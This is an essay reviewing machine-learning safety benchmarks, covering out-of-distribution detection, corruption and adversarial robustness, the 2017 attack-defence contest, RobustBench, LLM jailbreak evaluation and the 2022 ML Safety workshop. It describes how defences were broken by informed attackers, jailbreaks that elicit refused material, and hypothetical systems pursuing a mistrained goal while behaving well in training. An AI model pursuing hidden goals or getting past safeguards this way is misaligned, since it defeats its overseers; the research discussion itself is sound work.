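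The maximum-softmax baseline averaged 34.9% and ODIN 36.6%. Both did especially badly when automobiles were the class left out of training, scoring about 14%, probably because trucks were still in the training set. These figures are not directly comparable with those for the old pairs, because a random detector's average precision equals the share of anomalies in the test data. That share is about half when the two test sets are of similar size and lower here, which accounts for part of the drop. But it can't explain why the pixel detector went from near-perfect to nearly useless.

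Ahmed and Courville also made a harder version from closely related ImageNet classes. The baseline scored 21.2% with one of six kinds of spider missing, compared with 16.7% for guessing. It scored 23.9% with one of twelve breeds of hound missing, compared with 8.3% for guessing.

A different kind of method did better on the new tests. Ahmed and Courville trained the CIFAR-10 classifiers to predict both what an image showed and how far it had been rotated, which should force them to learn the shapes of objects. Average precision rose from 34.9% to 40.2%, a gain about three times as large as ODIN's, and ordinary accuracy rose from 96.0% to 96.8%. Accuracy alone was a poor guide to detection, since hiding part of each training image raised accuracy slightly, to 96.3%, but did not improve average precision, which was 34.4%.

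### ImageNet-OOD and what newer detectors notice

Researchers published many new detectors after 2019, and by 2023 they were testing them on ImageNet as well as on small images. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) tested whether the newer methods were better at detecting new kinds of objects or only changes in style.

This requires unfamiliar images that otherwise look like the familiar ones. The familiar images were the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes, and the team took the unfamiliar ones from the larger ImageNet collection, whose creators had gathered pictures in the same way. The team excluded any class that contains a familiar class or belongs to one, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also excluded all living things because ImageNet's category tree handles them inconsistently (it does not list cattle under "herbivore"). They then spent 20 hours choosing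 classes by hand, to avoid pairs that people confuse, such as viola and violin, and another six hours removing mislabelled images. This left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

The team ran nine detectors on 13 network architectures. The newer detectors were only slightly better than maximum softmax at detecting new objects in a familiar style, and they were more sensitive to changes of style. To make the comparison fair, the team used a separate network, trained on other pictures, to group images by visual distance from ImageNet. At similar distances, the newer detectors reacted more strongly to familiar objects in an unusual style, such as paintings, than to new objects. Some responded to style even when the classifier had random weights and so had learned nothing about objects.

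In one example from the paper, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich didn't change the classifier's answer, but it moved the photograph nearly 40% down the familiarity rankings of two newer detectors, ViM and ReAct.

Yang and colleagues found that the newer methods had done better on earlier benchmarks because of how they handled familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. The maximum-softmax detector tends to flag these images because the classifier is often unsure about them, and each flag counts as a false alarm on a test of new objects. Newer detectors flag fewer of them, so they score better without catching more new objects.

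Some researchers think users should care about a classifier's errors whatever their cause, so they want a detector to flag the images the classifier gets wrong and accept the ones it gets right. Studies that use this definition agree that no modern detector does better than maximum softmax. A method that doesn't account for the classifier's mistakes on familiar images leaves out useful information, at least for someone who wants to avoid acting on wrong answers.

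Maximum softmax measures how strongly a classifier favours one of the classes it knows over the others, which doesn't exactly answer either question. A blurred picture of a familiar animal may score low, while a new animal that looks like a familiar one may score high. Ahmed and Courville give the case of training data with only one furry animal. The classifier can identify that animal by its fur alone, and will then confidently give the same label to a furry animal with a completely different shape. Reading the classifier's confidence in a better way can't fix this, because the classifier never had to learn what distinguishes the two animals.

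The newer detectors beat older ones on established tests, gained almost nothing on a cleaner one, and still became popular. This is stronger evidence of a benchmark misdirecting research than the UCI case, where the reversal between methods came partly from mismatched baselines. But the detectors may also have become popular because they need little computation, which is partly why Yang and colleagues chose these nine. Many of the earlier tests on which they outperformed older ones also used ImageNet, so the small-image pairs were only partly responsible.

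### Repairs and the case for simple tests

ImageNet-OOD was one of several attempts to build a better test. Most of them fixed one fault and left or introduced another:

| Benchmark | Change | Remaining fault |
|---|---|---|
| Hold-out classes | All images come from one dataset | Backgrounds can give a class away, since most race cars are on race tracks |
| ImageNet-O | Unfamiliar classes from the larger ImageNet | Includes pastry dough, although dough is a familiar class |
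| Species | Photographs from outside ImageNet | Includes a mushroom that belongs to a familiar class |
| C-OOD | More classes from the larger ImageNet | Many "basin" pictures look just like familiar "lakeside" ones |
| NINCO and OpenImage-O | Unfamiliar images chosen by hand | The new sources may introduce differences in style |
| ImageNet-OOD | Same source, checked by hand | Contains no living things |

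The last fault matters because Ahmed and Courville's first example of a practical use was a tool that identifies wildlife from photographs and should refer possible new species to an expert. ImageNet-OOD can't test whether a method detects new species. A researcher who wanted to test detection of both new objects and new species would need at least two benchmarks, each with its own faults.

The main argument for simple dataset pairs is that they avoid this work. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), earlier studies of anomaly detection for deep classifiers often used poor or proprietary datasets. Reusing public datasets made evaluation much easier. Anyone with a trained CIFAR-10 classifier could test a new detector by downloading a second dataset and compare the result with everyone else's. The survey also describes maximum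 softmax as a general-purpose baseline that was still hard to beat five years later.

Ahmed and Courville accept part of this defence. They think the old tests may have some value as a first check on reliability or as a way to diagnose odd behaviour. A classifier that is 91% confident about random noise has a problem, and finding it doesn't require 26 hours of checking images by hand. An easy test is useful for finding methods that fail it, but it becomes a poor guide once nearly every method passes, because the remaining differences may have little to do with the problem researchers set out to solve.

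### Large pretrained models

By 2021, detection methods had near-perfect scores on the easy pairs of datasets. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) reported in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that several methods could tell CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of objects, from SVHN's house numbers with an AUROC close to 99%. At the 2021 workshop, they presented work on a harder pair, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, which contain different but related objects in similar pictures. The best earlier AUROC on that pair was about 85%.

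Their main change was to use a better network. They took Vision Transformers that had already trained on the larger ImageNet collection, and trained them further on CIFAR-100. Besides maximum softmax, they used a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance. This detector finds the average internal representation of each familiar class and measures how far a new image is from the nearest one, allowing for how widely the classes spread in each direction. All the networks in this table had the same kind of pretraining:

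| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 (%) | AUROC, maximum softmax (%) | AUROC, Mahalanobis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller BiT (ResNet) | 87.0 | 81.2 | 81.7 |
| Larger BiT (ResNet) | 91.6 | 83.7 | 90.1 |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4 | 90.2 | 95.3 |
| Vision Transformer | 91.0 | 91.9 | 95.5 |
| ResNet and transformer hybrid | 91.7 | 92.1 | 96.2 |

With a Vision Transformer, the 2016 maximum softmax baseline beat the best earlier method by about seven points. Switching to a stronger network helped more than most of the work on detectors had. The larger BiT model and the hybrid are almost equally accurate but score more than eight points apart with maximum softmax, so accuracy alone does not explain the improvement.

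The researchers tried the task themselves to see how hard it was, and scored 96%. Their version was easier because they only had to remember the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and they did not claim their score was the best people could do. Still, once a model matches its developers' score on the standard test, that test can measure little further improvement.

It is less clear that these models had become good at detecting unknown classes. The larger ImageNet collection covers about 21,000 categories, including everyday things such as cars and cats. A network's pretraining on that collection very probably included thousands of examples of the CIFAR-10 classes that the test treats as unfamiliar. The network therefore has to detect that a car is outside its current list of classes, which is easier than detecting a kind of object that was absent from all its training data. Detecting classes outside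 the list may be all that a user needs, but the result does not show how the network would handle truly new objects.

Two other results in the paper depend on knowing the outliers in advance. One labelled image from each unfamiliar class raised the AUROC to 98.7%, and ten raised it to 99.5%. With CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, the researchers reached 94.8% using only the names of the unfamiliar classes and no images. This is useful when a company can predict what will go wrong, and Fort and colleagues had in mind teams willing to collect examples. On DNA sequences, where everyday photographs are no help, the score rose from 66% to 77%, which left a lot of room for error.

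More capable models had largely solved the image pairs by 2021, partly because the images meant to be unfamiliar were no longer unfamiliar to them. This makes OOD scores hard to interpret as safety results, since training a bigger model on more data for commercial reasons can also raise them.

### Corrupted images and relative error

Researchers who studied corrupted images could deal with this problem. The 2019 workshop covered robustness to corruption, and two of its organisers, Hendrycks and Dietterich, had just published the main benchmark for it, ImageNet-C. It consists of ordinary ImageNet photographs with noise, blur, weather effects and compression added at five levels of severity. The objects stay the same, so a good classifier should still recognise them.

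A more accurate classifier will usually make fewer mistakes on the corrupted images too, even if corruption hurts it just as much. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined two scores for each type of corruption $c$. The first compares a classifier's error rates at the five levels with those of AlexNet, an older network that serves as a yardstick. The second, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each network's error on clean images:

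$$\text{Relative CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}-E_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

In an invented example, AlexNet misclassifies 40% of clean images and an average of 80% of corrupted ones. Model A's error rate rises from 24% to 60%, and model B's from 10% to 50%. B has the better plain score, 0.63 against 0.75. But corruption raises B's error rate by 40 percentage points and A's by only 36, so A has the better relative score, 0.90 against 1.00.

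Which score is better depends on the question. For a foggy road, B is the better classifier because it makes fewer mistakes in fog. But a researcher testing whether a new training method makes networks less sensitive to fog needs the relative score, to avoid crediting the method for general improvements in accuracy. A paper that reports only accuracy on corrupted images doesn't show whether its method reduced sensitivity to corruption.

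The overlap with general accuracy was known at the workshops. A 2021 poster by John Miller and colleagues had the subtitle "on the Strong Correlation Between Out-of-Distribution and In-Distribution Generalization". The usual OOD detection scores do not correct for this overlap. A version of AUROC that measured improvement over what a network's accuracy would predict might have shown earlier how much of the progress came from detectors and how much from better networks.

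### A familiar scene and the wrong goal

Both lines of research deal mainly with models that misread their inputs. Another paper at the 2021 workshop, "Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning" by Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco and colleagues, was about whether an agent keeps pursuing the right objective.

A delivery robot might train in buildings where the reception desk always has a large plant beside it. It could learn to take parcels to the desk or to the plant, and its developers would see no difference. In a building where the plant is at the other end of the hall, the robot may recognise everything around it and still leave the parcels by the plant.

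OOD detection could help here. The robot's two possible goals lead to different behaviour only in a situation that differs from training, and a detector that picked up the difference could make the robot stop and ask. But the detector would have to respond to the position of a plant. A maximum-softmax detector probably wouldn't, since the robot's vision system classifies what it sees with high confidence. The repaired benchmarks might even make the problem worse. Ahmed and Courville want an object recogniser to stay confident when a familiar object appears in an unusual place, which is sensible for object recognition, but here the unusual place is the only sign that the situation differs from training.

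A detector also works only if the situation differs from training in some way. If a system already had the wrong goal during training and behaved well because that served the goal, it could later act on that goal in a situation that looks completely ordinary.

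## Adversarial robustness and the fixed perturbation limit

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model fail. Research on OOD detection deals with whatever unfamiliar inputs happen to arrive, but here an opponent picks the worst one, so researchers first have to decide what the opponent may do. Most researchers defending image classifiers let the opponent alter an ordinary image by no more than a fixed amount, a change known as a norm-bounded perturbation. This rule favoured adversarial training more directly than any benchmark in the earlier cases favoured a method, because adversarial training optimises almost exactly what the benchmark measures.

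### Why a small, fixed change became the standard

Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a change too small for people to notice could make a good image classifier give a different answer. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy then proposed measuring how often this happens within a fixed distance of ordinary images. According to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which Goodfellow co-wrote, the three meant this as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and they hoped a solution would carry over to other problems.

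Adversarial robustness within a fixed perturbation limit was easy to evaluate because the test images didn't need new labels. A researcher who creates a new test image normally needs a person to say what it shows, but an image that is close enough to a labeled one can keep the same label.

The most common measure of closeness is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single number in the image:

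$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$$

Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a limit $\varepsilon$ of 8/255 lets an attacker move each red, green and blue value by up to eight steps. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these values, and the attacker may change them all. Suppose a simple classifier scales the values to lie between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and adds the results. If the attacker moves every value by 8/255 in the harmful direction, the total shifts by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96, even though each value has moved by only about 3% of its range.

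With the limit fixed, researchers can define robust accuracy as the share of test images that a classifier $f$ gets right under every allowed change:

$$\text{Robust accuracy}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{for all}\ \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\big]$$

That gives a single number for a leaderboard, but nobody can try every allowed change, and computing the exact value is infeasible for networks of useful size. In practice, researchers run an attack, a program that searches for harmful changes, and count the images the network still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on robustness because the attack can miss harmful changes. A weak attack can make a fragile model look robust, which caused most of the field's false claims of robustness.

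### Adversarial training

The formula also says how to train a model. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, made this objective its central object of study:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The loss $L$ is the penalty that a network with weights $\theta$ receives for its answer on the altered image $x+\delta$ when the correct label is $y$. Maximizing over $\delta$ finds the allowed change that increases this penalty the most. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages the worst-case penalty over examples from the data $D$, and minimizing over $\theta$ finds the weights that make this average as small as possible.

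Suppose one set of weights has an average loss of 0.1 on ordinary images and 3.0 on the worst allowed versions of them, while another has losses of 0.3 and 0.8. Ordinary training would select the first set, and adversarial training would select the second. During adversarial training, the program searches for damaging changes to a batch of images, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, and repeats. The search makes training much slower.

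Madry and colleagues pointed out that the objective specifies a clear goal and a quantitative measure of robustness. The survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) also notes that the formula both defines the training and measures its result. A method that trains on nearly the same quantity that the benchmark measures has an obvious advantage, provided that the benchmark's attacks are strong enough, which they were not in the first large contest.

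### The 2017 competition

Google Brain ran a competition on adversarial attacks and defences at NIPS 2017 (now NeurIPS). Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues justified it partly on safety grounds in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), arguing that someone might one day use similar weaknesses to take control of very powerful AI systems. They also thought that independent teams would test a defence harder than its inventors would.

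Entrants could submit a defence, an attack meant to cause any wrong answer, or one meant to cause a particular wrong answer. The organisers collected new photographs that fitted ImageNet's categories, labelled them with an existing classifier and checked the labels by hand. They released 1,000 images for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final round, whose deadline was 1 October 2017. For each batch of 100 images, they drew the perturbation limit at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255.

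Attackers had to fool unknown classifiers without sending them trial images, and defenders didn't know which attacks they would face. The one classifier attackers knew was the organisers' best baseline, a network that had been through a form of adversarial training. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that the network's developers released it after the first development round, so attackers could study it in full.

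The final round had 107 defences and 156 attacks, 91 of them aiming for any error and 65 for a particular one. The score of a defence $d$ was its average accuracy over all valid attacks $A$ and $N$ images:

$$\text{Score}(d)=\frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[d(a(I_k))=y_k\big]$$

Here $a(I_k)$ is the $k$-th image after alteration by attack $a$. After the contest, the organisers also calculated each defence's lowest accuracy against any single attack, but did not use it for the ranking.

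| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy against worst attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3 | 11.8 |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4 | 25.2 |
| Anil Thomas | 3 | 91.5 | 26.7 |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2 | 53.6 |
| Best baseline | 56 | 77.3 | 1.9 |

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks. If the organisers had ranked defences by their worst result, the 24th-place entry, Moraes, would have won. The worst result is more informative for security because a real attacker who finds one attack that works has no reason to use the other 155.

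TSAIL's defence was a denoiser, a second network that estimates what the attacker added to an image and subtracts it before the image reaches the classifier. The team trained it so that the classifier's internal response to the cleaned image would match its response to the original, unattacked one. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) reports that, for the contest, the team trained the denoiser on 14 kinds of attack and averaged the outputs of four protected classifiers. This works well against attacks that resemble those used in training, as many in the contest did.

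*On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, April 2018) tested the denoiser against an attacker who knows exactly how it works. Athalye and Carlini used the team's released code and an existing attack without modification. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0% at a perturbation limit of 4/255, the smallest in the contest, and the attack could make the classifier give every image a label the attacker chose. The contest entry combined four such denoisers, but this probably would not have protected it, since an informed attacker can target the combination.

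The denoiser's inventors had not claimed it could withstand this. They said their tests covered "oblivious" attackers, who don't know a defence is present. Carlini had helped define that category, and he and Athalye replied that its only purpose was to show that some defences fail even against an extremely weak opponent. A serious attacker will consider that a defence may be in place and try to get around it.

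The comparison helps show the benchmark's influence because the perturbation limit stayed the same. The denoiser scored 18 points higher than an adversarially trained baseline against uninformed attackers, although the public release put that baseline at a disadvantage. But the denoiser was worthless against an informed attacker. The benchmark's assumption about the attacker's knowledge therefore mattered at least as much as the limit.

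### RobustBench and the end of many false claims

The denoiser was one of many defences that failed. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 that three follow-up papers had shown to be weaker than their inventors reported. Most attacks follow the gradient, which indicates how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss. Often the defence had only made the gradient useless, without removing the harmful changes. Gilmer and colleagues described one warning sign, "hardness inversion", in which a model appears more robust to a stronger attacker than to a weaker one. Such a result must be wrong, because the stronger attacker could always copy the weaker one.

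Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) responded with *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard whose organisers run the tests themselves. They test each model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning, so a team can't get a good score by running the attack badly. The attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous ones. Entrants must supply the trained model and a public paper.

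The organisers also excluded three kinds of defence that tend to defeat automated tests without being robust: models whose gradients are generally zero, models that behave randomly, and models that solve an optimisation problem for every input. Outsiders may submit stronger attacks designed for a particular model, and the leaderboard then shows the lower result.

For example, one entry's inventors had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%. Almost all of the last part of the drop came from the only attack in the set that doesn't use gradients. This was suspicious because attacks that use gradients have more information and should do better. When the organisers ran the gradient-free attack with more attempts, accuracy fell to 7.4%. They then added an automatic warning for this pattern.

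Croce, Sehwag and colleagues presented RobustBench as a contributed talk at ICLR's workshop on Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems on 7 May 2021. According to ICLR (2021), the workshop gave the paper an honourable mention and $500 from Open Philanthropy, which funds work on risks from AI. The workshop paper, *RobustBench* (2021), covered 46 CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 limit and found that several published claims were greatly overstated.

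In the longer October 2021 version, the best model at that limit had 66.56% robust accuracy and 92.23% accuracy on unaltered images. The paper describing that model had been public since March, two months before the workshop. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the list had grown to 98 models, and the best robust accuracy was 75.28%, with 93.6% on unaltered images. None of the 98 models dates from after 2024, possibly because researchers moved to language models.

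The record-holder uses *MeanSparse* (2024), a modification made to a network after adversarial training. In a separate test, the model withstood a single standard attack on 78.2% of images. Under AutoAttack, the figure is about three points lower, so the choice of attack still matters even for a well-tested model. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) argues that researchers still don't compare attacks rigorously enough, and offers a leaderboard for attacks.

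### Which methods the standard favoured

The best entries in 2021 all used variants of adversarial training with refinements such as extra data, as did the network underlying the 2026 record-holder. Tianyu Pang, whose team won the 2017 contest with a denoiser, said in a talk after the contest that work on defences had converged on adversarial training.

RobustBench probably did not start the preference for adversarial training, since Kurakin and colleagues already thought in 2018 that it was probably the most popular defence in research papers. The leaderboard's exclusions may have helped adversarial training by keeping out some rival approaches, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge that they could bias the leaderboard. But they knew of no competitive defence that relied only on zero gradients, and researchers had repeatedly broken defences of the excluded kinds. The exclusions mostly removed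 methods that had looked good because of poor tests. The older decision to measure robustness within a fixed perturbation limit did more to favour adversarial training, because the method minimises errors within that limit.

The robust models were less accurate on unaltered images, which the main score doesn't measure. Bunzel compared the 98 CIFAR-10 models with ordinary classifiers. On unaltered images they averaged 87.5%, 12 points below the best ordinary model's 99.5% and 7.6 points below ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. RobustBench publishes accuracy on unaltered images, but a reader who sees 84% can't tell whether robustness lowered it by two points or ten without knowing what an ordinary model would score.

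Robust models also did worse on some of the other workshops' benchmarks. Croce and colleagues found that most robust models were underconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21% for the robust models and 4% for an ordinary one, though a simple rescaling closed much of it. Many were also worse at OOD detection. The top model on this leaderboard could therefore score badly on calibration, which other safety workshops treated as a goal in its own right.

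There may also be little left to gain on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated that matching human performance with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. People scored only about 90% on the attacked images, because about a tenth of the images no longer fitted their original labels. The benchmark was easy to run because every image within the perturbation limit was assumed to keep its label. The human study was small, but it challenges that assumption.

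### Whether the rules match real threats

Gilmer and colleagues accepted that the fixed limit had made research easier to compare. They objected that papers presented it as a security problem when hardly any real attacker would obey it. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes to an image they had not chosen, and found no compelling example.

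Papers often gave the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. The attacker could instead knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because some blow down in the wind. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing do try to fool automated detectors, but they crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind the changes. Spammers write their messages from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to.

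Gilmer and colleagues also tested how well robustness within the limit extends to changes outside it. They used the best defence for MNIST digits, which Madry's team had built and nobody had broken under the standard rules. Its accuracy fell to 0% when they altered only the background and left the digit readable. Drawing random lines across the image also fooled it, after a median of six tries. Both changes are far outside the limit, so the defence had not failed at the task it was built for. But someone who relied on it to read digits in the presence of an attacker would have been badly misled.

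Even an attacker who changes nothing can simply wait for a mistake, and a defence that lowers ordinary accuracy makes this easier. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets 99.5% of unaltered images right and none of the attacked ones. If a share $q$ of inputs comes from attackers who stay within the limit, the 2026 record-holder makes fewer mistakes overall when

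$$75.28\,q>(99.5-93.6)(1-q)$$

That requires $q$ to exceed 7.3%. For a model with the average scores of the 98 models, the threshold is about 18%. Few services face attacks on that share of their inputs. However, a successful attack may do much more harm than an ordinary mistake, which would lower the threshold.

In the paper, Goodfellow disagreed with some of this, arguing that ordinary test images don't represent the conditions of use either. He also argued that counting errors understates the importance of some, because an attacker can find them easily and repeat them on many models. He defended research on small changes as basic science that might later help with security.

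Defenders of the fixed limit usually argue that the narrow problem has to be solved first. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient. An attacker with no limit can also make small changes, so a model that fails the narrow test can't pass a broader one. That reasoning is correct, but it doesn't show that working on the narrow test is the quickest way to pass the broader one, and the digit experiment is evidence that it may not be.

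Adversarial robustness also matters for alignment, even when there is no human attacker. Developers often train AI systems with a reward model, a network that learns from people's judgments to score another system's behaviour. Training pushes the system towards whatever scores highly, including behaviour that the reward model overrates, so the reward model has to withstand something much like an attack. Gilmer and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people optimise for it, and the same law applies to reward models. However, a system in training isn't restricted to small changes to an existing answer. The general problem of withstanding optimisation is clearly relevant to alignment, but a high score at 8/255 is little evidence that anyone has solved it.

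### From images to language models

Research has since moved to language models, where the main concern is jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce material its developers trained it to refuse. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that the fixed perturbation limit doesn't transfer well to this problem. With images, the right answer depends on the input, so researchers needed a limit that kept the original answer correct. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, for example, is not an attack. A language model, by contrast, should refuse to help build a bomb however the request is worded, so there is no natural starting point from which to measure a change.

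Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, compared the two fields in similar terms. Together the two papers describe these differences:

| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| A successful attack | Causes a wrong label | Causes harmful output, which people define differently |
| What attackers may do | Make changes within a fixed limit | Write any text, and sometimes retrain the model |
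| Automated attacks | Reliably break undefended models | Often do worse than skilled people |
| Models under test | Mostly open | Often closed, and updated without notice |

Schwinn and colleagues think earlier robustness research made little progress because researchers chased better benchmark numbers without testing their defences properly. Many of those defences were later broken by standard attacks that already existed when the papers came out. But Schwinn and colleagues don't blame the fixed limit, which they describe as incomplete but tractable. The limit made basic checks possible. For example, an attacker with no limit can always fool an image classifier by swapping the image, so if a defence seems to survive that, the test must be faulty.

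Researchers can't easily run this check on language models, because automated attacks often fail even on undefended ones. A low success rate may therefore mean either that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. In one study that Schwinn and colleagues cite, combining human-written prompts with automated search raised attack success rates to nearly 100%, which suggests that earlier tests had overstated robustness.

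Scoring is a problem too. Researchers commonly ask another language model to judge whether an output is harmful, and many implementations count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. Rando and colleagues warn that a defence can score almost perfectly by filtering outputs with a model similar to the judge, while still letting through harmful outputs that the judge misses.

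Both papers recommend returning to smaller, clearly defined problems. Schwinn and colleagues want separate scores for separate harms. For example, some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it, so a combined score mixes differences in robustness with differences in policy. Schwinn and colleagues also want open models and community leaderboards, similar to those RobustBench provided for images.

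Rando and colleagues also set out the opposing view, that the field has abandoned toy problems because it is finally working on real security. Gilmer and colleagues had asked for something close to this change in 2018, and it has made progress harder to measure. Newer models resist more attacks on average, but Rando and colleagues think that worst-case security has barely improved. The 2017 contest's ranking did not separate the two. They suggest judging papers by their purpose. A security paper can be useful if it shows that a real system is vulnerable, even when nobody can define the harm exactly. A paper that aims at scientific understanding should study a problem precise enough for others to check the answer.

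A precisely defined robustness problem for text might allow only jailbreaks that add a prefix of fixed length, but researchers have mostly avoided such limits. A leaderboard for this problem could expose weak defences, as RobustBench did. The digit experiment suggests that the top-ranked defences might still fail if an attacker put the extra text elsewhere.

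## The 2022 NeurIPS ML Safety workshop and its trojan detection contest

At the earlier workshops, authors could explain how their work might matter for advanced AI, but this earned them no credit on any benchmark. According to the ML Safety Newsletter, the organisers of the ML Safety workshop at NeurIPS in December 2022 offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for papers that discussed how they related to reducing catastrophic or existential risks from AI. (An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe.) By comparison, RobustBench's honourable mention at an ICLR workshop in 2021 had come with $500.

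Dan Hendrycks, who had helped run the ICML workshops, also helped organise the 2022 NeurIPS ML Safety workshop. It covered four areas: robustness (withstanding attackers and unusual events), monitoring (detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour in models), alignment (building models that represent human values and pursue them safely) and systemic safety (using machine learning against wider hazards, such as cyberattacks).

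### Why the organisers wanted benchmarks

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, had set out the four areas the year before and argued that safety depends on all of them. A system with well-chosen objectives could still pursue the wrong goal after an extreme event, and attackers could still take over the software it runs on. They divided the areas into 12 problems and rated each from 1 to 3 on importance, neglectedness and tractability. These are six of them:

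| Problem | Area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Monitoring | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Hidden functionality | Monitoring | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Proxy gaming | Alignment | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Adversarial robustness | Robustness | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Value clarification | Alignment | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unintended consequences | Alignment | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Proxy gaming means scoring well on a measure without achieving the goal it is meant to represent. Value clarification means working out which values a system ought to pursue. An importance of 3 means progress would directly reduce the more plausible risks of permanent catastrophe. A tractability of 1 means even a large research effort would probably achieve little for now.

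If these ratings are right, the critics' contrast between tractable and important problems is too simple, because anomaly detection gets the top rating for both. But the ratings are opinions, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a rough sketch. Hendrycks also had a stake in the anomaly detection rating, because he co-wrote the standard baseline for OOD detection, a branch of that field. And the only two problems with the lowest tractability rating are both alignment problems, so researchers who chose by tractability would still have moved away from them.

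Hendrycks was open about wanting to steer researchers with benchmarks. His Center for AI Safety essay *Devising ML Metrics*, which Thomas Woodside helped to draft in 2022, argues that anyone who wants to influence the field or popularise a new subfield has to define a metric for it. It says a good benchmark produces a single number with a clear floor and ceiling. Current methods should do badly on it, because researchers who see a score of 90% will assume there is little left to do. The code should be easy to run, and the first paper should include a method that beats a trivial baseline, to show that progress is possible. Hendrycks advises against human judges, partly because they are expensive and partly because needing them suggests that nobody has properly defined the problem.

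This is good advice for attracting ordinary machine-learning researchers, but it rules out a lot. It's hard to imagine, for example, a test of value clarification that needs no human judgment. Hendrycks's solution is to find a "microcosm", a small problem whose relevance as a benchmark depends on how closely it resembles the large one.

### The papers and the risk prize

*ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety*, a digest from the week of the workshop, describes 15 of the accepted papers. Five best fit robustness, five monitoring and five alignment, judging by the digest's descriptions. The robustness group includes a paper on attacks against malware detectors that could also go under systemic safety, which has no other papers among the 15.

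The alignment papers include an experiment in which debate did not help people answer questions better, and a proof that some goals can't be expressed as maximising a numerical reward. Alignment papers make up a larger share of the digest than they did of a similar workshop three years earlier. The Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) counted only 5 of 35 accepted papers on long-term safety or value alignment. But the digest's writers chose the papers they found most interesting, for readers who follow AI safety, so they probably picked more alignment papers than a random sample would contain.

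Three of the 15 papers were about adversarial attacks on classifiers and two were about out-of-distribution inputs, both older subjects with benchmarks established long before 2022. The digest rarely mentions datasets, so it doesn't show how many of these papers used those benchmarks.

The risk prize probably changed how authors described their work more than what they studied. It rewarded an explanation that authors could add to a finished paper. Entrants had to engage with existing arguments about existential risk or with strategies for reducing it, but they didn't have to choose a different problem. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide to writing such analyses, came out in June, and submissions closed on 30 September. That left three and a half months, which is enough time to write a few pages about risk but not much time to plan and finish a new research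 project.

The prize could still have had a delayed effect if writing the analysis persuaded some authors to choose their next project differently. Detecting this would require comparing the later papers of authors who wrote an analysis with those of similar authors who did not. Even then, the prize might not explain a difference, because people who already cared about existential risk would have been more likely to enter.

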